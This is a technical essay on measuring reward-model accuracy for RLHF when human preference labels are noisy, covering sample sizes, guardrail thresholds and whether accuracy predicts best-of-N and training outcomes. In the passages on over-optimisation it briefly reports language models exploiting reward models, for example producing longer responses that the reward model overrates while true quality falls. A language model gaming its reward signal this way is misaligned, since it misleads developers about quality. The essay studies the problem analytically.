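Log loss depends on calibration as well as order. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but its margins are three times too large, its log loss is 0.713, worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair a probability of 50%. Dividing all its scores by three would correct the margins without changing any ranking. A developer who uses only the ranking should fit a scaling constant on separate data before comparing log losses, because log loss may otherwise penalise a model for an error in scale that doesn't affect the ranking.

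Log loss gives even less weight to close pairs than accuracy does. Reversing the sign of a margin of 2 adds 1.52 to the loss, while reversing a margin of 0.2 adds 0.02. That ratio is 76 to 1, compared with 7.6 to 1 for accuracy. Log loss is a good measure of how well a model predicts people's choices, but a bad substitute for sign accuracy.

Graded labels are a similar target that carries more information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* models grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", along with ties, as ranges on a single scale. The labeller is assumed to give the grade whose range contains the margin plus a random error, and the reward model learns the boundaries from the data. On held-out comparisons, its predicted grade was within one level of the labeller's about 85% of the time.

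The grade also helps estimate the chance of a flip. Suppose the margin is 1, there are no ties, and labellers answer "much better" when the noisy difference exceeds 1.5 in either direction. Under the logistic formula, a "much better" label favours the wrong response 17% of the time and a "slightly better" label 35% of the time. However, the model assumes that all labellers use the same boundaries, so a person who calls everything "much better" would seem more certain than they are.

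You can't tell from a vote share how much of the disagreement comes from a small difference in reward and how much from large noise. Fang and colleagues model each response's reward as a bell curve with its own average and noise level. Doubling all the averages and noise levels leaves every choice probability unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether it passes a low standard and one for whether it passes a high standard.

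For example, the low standard might be set at 0 and the high one at 1. If 84% of labellers say a response passes the low standard and 50% say it passes the high one, its average reward is 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% say it passes the low standard and 50% still say it passes the high one, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. This resembles asking about the outside option twice, with different thresholds. Fang and colleagues' experiments used extra labels generated by other reward models and language-model judges, so people's own standards remain untested.

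### Labels with an answer key

When a program can check the answer, the developer can avoid choice noise. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built part of the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations this way in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They took prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each wrote 32 responses to a prompt, and automatic checks, such as running the code, marked every response right or wrong. A reward model passes a pair if it scores the right response above the wrong one.

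The best reward model in their comparison passed 69% of pairs on average, with 79% in mathematics and 59% in science. Random choices could explain such a shortfall if the labels came from humans, but they can't explain it here. But a language model can give a right answer for bad reasons, for example by guessing on a multiple-choice question and adding nonsensical reasoning. Frick and colleagues therefore usually dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% of responses were right. They also dropped most prompts on which more than 90% were right, because these were too easy.

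Under these labels, a response is better if it is correct. Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That assumption is reasonable for an equation, but it doesn't help when two explanations are both correct and one is clearer.

The other part of their benchmark has 16,038 human votes from Arena. Its size doesn't raise the ceiling on accuracy, although they write that it mitigates the noise in individual labels. Noise matters less for another measure they use, which compares how the reward model and the voters rank 20 language models. Each pair of language models has about 84 votes, so random flips partly cancel out. The ranking comparison shows whether a reward model can recognise the better system, but in use it often has to choose between responses from the same system.

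When measuring accuracy on human votes, they leave out ties, as many developers do. This raises the accuracy ceiling but changes what the test measures. If labellers declared a tie on every close pair in the example, model A would have a choice accuracy of 88% on the remaining wide pairs, and model B 73%. The noise would be lower, and A's lead would be larger because the test would exclude the pairs on which B is better. A developer whose reward model has to separate similar responses needs to keep the close pairs.

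Developers can also construct pairs so that one response is clearly worse. RewardBench, for example, pairs correct code with buggy code and includes prompts that a model should refuse. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark has 2,985 pairs in 23 subtasks. People checked the benchmark's labels by hand. If such a check confirmed 49 out of 50 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels would run from almost zero to about 11%, so a small audit can rule out heavy noise but cannot rule out an error rate of a few per cent.

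Clean labels don't guarantee a useful test. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 language models, and all scored about 90–95% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, too close together to separate reliably. Frick and colleagues object that artificial mistakes may not resemble those a language model makes naturally. They found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2, still emphasizes checkable labels, so it also leaves out much of what people care about in a response.

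### Simulated labellers

Only simulation gives the developer both the true sign and any number of noisy choices for the same item. The developer can then test a correction by comparing the corrected score with the score computed from the true signs.

Rho and Lee's film-review experiment had a simulated labeller, but its reported results appear to use the true sign. We can estimate what the results would have been if scored against the labeller's choices. For simplicity, we assume that every returned response has a true score of +1 or −1, the least noisy values in the simulation, and that the labeller accepts or rejects each response separately. Each label then differs from the true sign 27% of the time. Applying this rate to Rho and Lee's counts gives the following results.

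| | Standard, true sign | Standard, choices | Guardrail, true sign | Guardrail, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 88.0% | 67.6% | 94.3% | 70.5% |
| Recall | 95.4% | 92.1% | 65.7% | 61.6% |
| False positive rate | 54.1% | 79.2% | 15.8% | 45.6% |

If the guardrail were scored against observed choices, it would seem to accept almost half of the unacceptable responses, three times the true share. Its measured gain in precision would shrink from 6.3 points to 2.9. The two methods would still rank the same on all three metrics, but a developer with a target false positive rate could reject a guardrail that meets that target.

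The developer can't use a simulation to find out how noisy real labellers are. If the simulated errors are independent Gumbel draws, a correction that assumes such errors will do well. Fiedler notes that the simulations in that paper favoured corrections fitted to each model, and that failures on real data can be worse. A more demanding test would make some errors lopsided, or have several labellers make the same mistake, and check whether the correction still ranks the models correctly.

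### Is one choice the best approximation?

Rho and Lee call the observed choice "the best available approximation" to the sign of the reward. Under their choice model, this is correct for labelling a single response with one vote and no other information.

The claim is weaker for the metrics they compute from those labels. If flips are about equally common on all items and the developer has a good estimate of f, the constant-rate corrections bring accuracy, precision, recall and the false positive rate closer to their true values without any new labels. If f varies, a random sample of trusted labels gives an unbiased estimate, which single choices can't provide no matter how many the developer collects. Rho and Lee could use neither option with only one choice per set, since that doesn't reveal f.

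Their data could instead be scored by average log loss on held-out choice sets, which requires no approximation. This would measure how well the model predicts what labellers do, including how often they reject everything. It would not measure how many responses the model gives a reward of the wrong sign, so a developer who needs that number has to pay for repeated or checked labels.

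## What the noise does to decisions based on reward-model scores

Whether repeated or checked labels are worth paying for depends on what the developer is deciding. Noise mostly makes choosing between two reward models slower and more expensive, but it can make an acceptance threshold very misleading. Other problems often matter more than noise when the developer wants to predict how a language model will turn out.

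### Choosing between two reward models

Suppose two reward models get 90% and 85% of the true signs right, and each observed choice is flipped with probability f = 30%. Their expected accuracies on observed choices are 66% and 64%. The noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2f, which is 0.4 here, so a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 2.

To work out how many pairs are needed, the developer can score each pair +1 if only the first model matches the choice, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap in choice accuracy. Only pairs on which the models disagree affect this gap, and each of these scores +1 or −1 with or without noise, because exactly one model matches the label.

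If the models disagree on a share D of the pairs, the variance of the score is D minus the square of the gap, which is close to D when the gap is small. The developer therefore needs about

n = z² × D / gap²

pairs, where z depends on how certain the answer has to be. Noise leaves D unchanged and multiplies the gap by 1 − 2f, so it multiplies n by 1/(1 − 2f)². At f = 30% the factor is 6.25.

The table assumes that the models disagree on 20% of pairs and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap at the 5% significance level.

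| Flip probability | Apparent gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 620 |
| 10% | 4 points | 970 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,700 |
| 30% | 2 points | 3,900 |
| 40% | 1 point | 15,700 |

Running a reward model takes little compute, so the developer can score 3,900 unlabelled pairs with both models and send labellers only the roughly 780 pairs on which the models disagree. Testing each model on its own set of pairs would take about 8,900 labels per model.

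The relevant f is the flip probability on the pairs where the models disagree. It is probably higher than the test-set average, because two good models will mostly disagree on close pairs. If f is 40% on those pairs, the developer needs 15,700 pairs, even if the average is 30%. If labels flip more often on the pairs that one model gets right, the models' ranking can reverse, as it did with models A and B, and collecting more pairs with one label each won't correct it.

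Gaps near the top of a leaderboard are often too small to interpret. Frick and colleagues list top accuracies of 68.59%, 68.52%, 67.71% and 67.33% on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Most of these scores come from language models prompted to act as judges. If two adjacent entries disagree on 20% of the 16,038 votes, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.7 points. Only one of the seven gaps between the top eight entries is larger. Two of the eight scored 66.56% and 66.46%, and a developer would need about 1.6 million votes to tell them apart reliably.

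A small gap in scores doesn't show that two models are equally good. With f at 30%, a 0.7-point gap in accuracy on human choices corresponds to almost 2 points of sign accuracy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 models all scored between 60% and 70% on the human votes, and concluded that accuracy no longer separates models well. Noise alone could produce this bunching, because at f = 30% every model with a sign accuracy between 75% and 100% would score between 60% and 70%.

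Chance also usually inflates the top score in a long list of models. Suppose 20 equally good models are scored on 1,000 pairs, and any two of them disagree on 20% of the pairs. The top model will score about 1.9 points above the average by chance. A developer who divided that lead by 0.4 to correct for noise would overestimate the model's advantage in sign accuracy by almost 5 points.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

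A company that uses a reward model as a guardrail wants to know what share of the responses users see will be unacceptable. That share is one minus precision, which depends on both the reward model's errors and how often the language model writes something acceptable. Rho and Lee interpret the false positive rate as this share, but it is the share of unacceptable responses that pass the guardrail, so it would be the wrong number even with perfect labels.

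Choice noise widens the difference. The table again uses the reward model with a true recall of 90%, a true false positive rate of 10% and a flip probability of 27%.

| Truly acceptable before filtering | False positive rate on choices | Delivered responses that are unacceptable | Delivered responses that a labeller would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 31% | 41% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 10% | 31.5% |
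| 80% | 58% | 3% | 28% |

As the language model improves, the measured rate rises to 58%, but the share of delivered responses that are unacceptable falls from 31% to 3%. A company that mistook the 58% for a failure rate might withdraw the system when it was working best.

Raising the threshold until the measured rate looks safe can be very wasteful. If half of the responses are acceptable, 27% of labels flip, and the company requires a measured rate of 5%, even a model that never accepts an unacceptable response must reject at least 81% of the acceptable ones.

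The company can support a more modest claim by testing the responses it delivers. It takes a random sample of them, asks a labeller to accept or reject each one on its own, and reports the share rejected. If the labellers resemble the users, this estimates how often users would reject what they get, without a choice model. The company can compare two thresholds the same way.

The rejection rate also limits the share of responses that can be unacceptable. By definition, labellers would reject an unacceptable response more than half the time, so the unacceptable share is at most twice the rejection rate. If labellers reject 28% of the delivered responses, at most 56% are unacceptable. This limit is loose, since the true figure in the last row is 3%, and noise keeps the limit from getting much tighter. Even if every delivered response had a reward of 2, labellers would reject 12% of them and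 the limit would be 24%. To claim that fewer than 5% are unacceptable, the company needs several votes on each response in the sample, or labels from people it trusts to judge correctly.

The sample used to measure the false-positive rate has to come from the complete system. In Rho and Lee's simulation, the number of false positives doubled when the system picked from 32 candidates instead of one, so a rate measured on single random responses doesn't apply to best-of-N selection.

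### Predicting the result of best-of-N selection

Developers also use accuracy to guess which reward model will produce the best language model, because training one with each candidate is expensive. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works by fine-tuning ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the "golden" one, which stood in for latent reward, and the other nine as imperfect copies. They measured each copy's agreement with the golden model, optimised a language model for the copy's scores, and compared the gain in golden reward with the gain from optimising for the golden model directly.

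The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, mainly because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The golden model's scores determined the right answers, so choice noise in the test labels can't explain these differences.

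They also work through a simple case in which a reward model's score is the latent reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. If ρ is the correlation between score and latent reward, then

sign accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and best-of-N selection achieves a share ρ of the gain that perfect scores would give. We can add normally distributed choice noise that puts the ceiling at 70%.

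| Sign accuracy | Choice accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63.6% | 71% |
| 90% | 68.9% | 95% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 100% |

Choice accuracy ranks the models correctly, but a 5-point difference in it corresponds to a 24-point difference in the result. A developer who mistook 68.9% for sign accuracy would expect the second model to achieve 56% of the possible gain instead of 95%. In the real experiments, however, some reward models fell well outside the predicted relationship, and with some golden models the golden reward declined as selection intensified.

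Accuracy on clean labels predicts best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests. The results correlated at 0.87 with scores on RewardBench 2, where most labels don't depend on anyone's taste.

Testing more responses per prompt can also help. With five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation in Wen and colleagues' experiment rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the reported variation between test sets. Wen and colleagues also ran a test with Bradley–Terry noise in the labels and a fixed total number of comparisons. Extra responses still helped for best-of-N, though the benefit faded quickly when that total was small, and they made no significant difference for PPO.

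*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with a stricter test, in which the reward model has to score the winning response above every losing one. Results on this test generally tracked best-of-N performance better than pairwise results did.

### Predicting the result of training

Frick and colleagues ran the closest test of whether accuracy on human choices predicts what people think of the trained model. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each using a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its copy of Llama was trained to prefer the top response to another one. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and no reinforcement-learning loop. Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models, without knowing which was which.

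Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the final Arena score, with a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and a metric picked as the best of many will usually predict less well on new models. The Arena scores were noisy too, and the best trained model would beat the worst in only about 56% of votes. Four of the nine finished slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error.

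One comparison of how reward models and voters rank 20 language models averaged out much of the choice noise, but its results had almost no correlation with the final scores. Reducing noise therefore helps little if the measure no longer tests whether the reward model can tell individual responses apart.

Several studies found causes of failure unrelated to label noise. One possible cause is that the scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. To test this, they squeezed the true scores together without changing their order. A language model trained on these perfectly accurate scores improved more slowly than ones trained with less accurate reward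 models, the best of which correctly ranked 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. For best-of-N, however, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Noise in the training labels could cause this problem indirectly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping labels shrank the reward margins long before it reduced accuracy much. If the developer doesn't rescale the scores, the smaller margins might slow training, and an accuracy test would barely detect them. In the same experiments, a reward model trained on pure noise still ordered responses by length, which a language model could learn to exploit.

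A mismatch between the reward model and the language model can also hurt training. Malik and colleagues trained language models by PPO with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all gave similarly good results, but performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different family than the language model or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results.

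Over-optimisation is probably the best-known cause. As training continues, the language model produces more responses that the reward model overrates, and true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. Fang and colleagues compared three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-N selection, but two of them soon led to worse responses under PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar failure and attributes part of a smaller reward model's apparent success to longer responses. Response length stayed much more stable with a larger reward model.

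Which judge looks better can also depend on when they are compared. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a specially trained judge with an off-the-shelf one. The language model trained with the specially trained judge reached a rating of 803 from a stronger judge, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the model trained with the off-the-shelf judge.

Lai and colleagues show how little accuracy can reveal about a reward model. They compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The models scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, but one led to steady improvement in the language model and the other to a collapse. Noise might hide a difference on the two benchmarks with human preferences, but the models also scored about the same on RewardBench 2. Their reasoning on that benchmark differed more,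 with a judge finding that 37% of the worse model's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasoning, compared with 20% for the better one.

### How much of the weak link is noise?

If flips are equally common on all pairs, noise can weaken the correlation between choice accuracy and later results only through sampling error. Suppose the sign accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the flip rate f is 30%. Their expected choice accuracies then have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the test has 1,000 pairs and any two models disagree on 20% of them, sampling adds an error of about 1 point to each model's relative score. A correlation of 0.80 between sign accuracy and later results would then appear as 0.72 when measured with choice accuracy, or as 0.79 with 16,000 pairs.

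Evenly spread noise therefore can't explain a weak link on a large test. Noise that varies from pair to pair could do more damage, because it can change how the models rank. Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect by giving less weight to pairs with uncertain labels. They measured certainty by having two large language models vote ten times each on every pair. The weighting didn't improve the correlation with best-of-N results. But language models' votes may be a poor guide to how much people disagree, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the weighting made the test easier.

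A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing the reward model on responses from the language model being trained. This is straightforward when an answer key exists. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 responses from a training run and found that the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy throughout, with no sign of over-optimisation.

A developer can forecast some effects of changing the reward model without knowing which responses are truly better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, score the current language model's responses with the old and new reward models. If scores rise more for longer responses to the same prompt, they predict that responses will get longer, in proportion to the covariance between length and the change in score. The forecast needs no human labels,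 so choice noise doesn't enter it. In 54 training runs, the method explained 82% of the changes in formatting and length.

Quality is harder to forecast. Wang and colleagues predicted how far the training reward would exceed the reward from stronger models, which they used as the standard. Over the first 30 steps, they ranked the changes almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order had reversed for reward models they had deliberately altered, but it held for three real upgrades.

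### Which target suits which use?

The observed choice is the obvious target for a developer who wants to know which answer users will pick. Frick and colleagues' experiment supports this, since accuracy on Arena votes predicted later Arena votes better than accuracy on checkable answers did. But the two sets of voters may share habits as well as preferences. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, such as length and formatting, the advantage of human votes shrank slightly and the correlations for checkable answers did not change.

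If the probabilities themselves matter, for example in simulating a population of users, the developer should test calibration too. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models tend to rank high on RewardBench 2, but the calibration ranking and the benchmark ranking differ. Calibration seems to matter much less for selecting responses. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, calibration error correlated at only 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with PPO results.

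Selecting a response depends on how the reward model orders the candidates, which is a reason to score the model against the true sign. Sriraman and Block prove that if a reward model misorders few pairs of typical responses, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate. They also show that misordering few pairs doesn't guarantee a high average reward. Suppose 1% of responses are disastrous, with a reward of −100, and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reward model that ranks the disastrous responses highest and orders the rest correctly misorders only 2% of pairs. If we draw two responses and keep the one it scores higher, that response beats a random one 65.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a perfect model. But its average reward is −1.3, compared with −0.5 for a random response.

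Someone who cares about rare disasters needs the margin, which is the size of the score difference, or a separate test for such disasters. Reinforcement learning also depends on margins, because they affect how fast the language model learns. But margins are harder to estimate than the signs of the differences.

When people want different things, the best target may be each user's own preference, though this requires information about each user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

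### What an evaluation report should state

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward-model researchers should adopt shared practices for handling ties, checking calibration and measuring performance on individual comparisons, as machine translation researchers have begun to do. Because of choice noise, readers also need to know a few more things. The entries on the right are invented.

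| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Single choices by paid annotators |
| Labels per item | One on 4,000 pairs, and a second on 1,000 of them |
| Estimated ceiling | 65–77%, because two annotators agreed 65% of the time |
| Ties | 20% of comparisons, left out of the 4,000 |
| Base rate | Annotators accepted 62% of responses shown alone |

How ties are counted can change a score by several points. If people call 200 of 1,000 comparisons a tie and the reward model matches 560 of the other 800 choices, its accuracy is 70% with the ties excluded. Counting each tie as half a match, as Sriraman and Block do when only one side has a tie, lowers it to 66%.

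The base rate should come from responses shown one at a time, and the report should identify it as the share of responses that people accepted. If 27% of labels flip, a 62% acceptance rate means that about 76% of responses are truly acceptable.

A report that compares two models should also give the number of pairs on which they disagreed. If they disagreed on 800 of the 4,000 pairs and the first model matched the choice on 440 of those, it leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.4.
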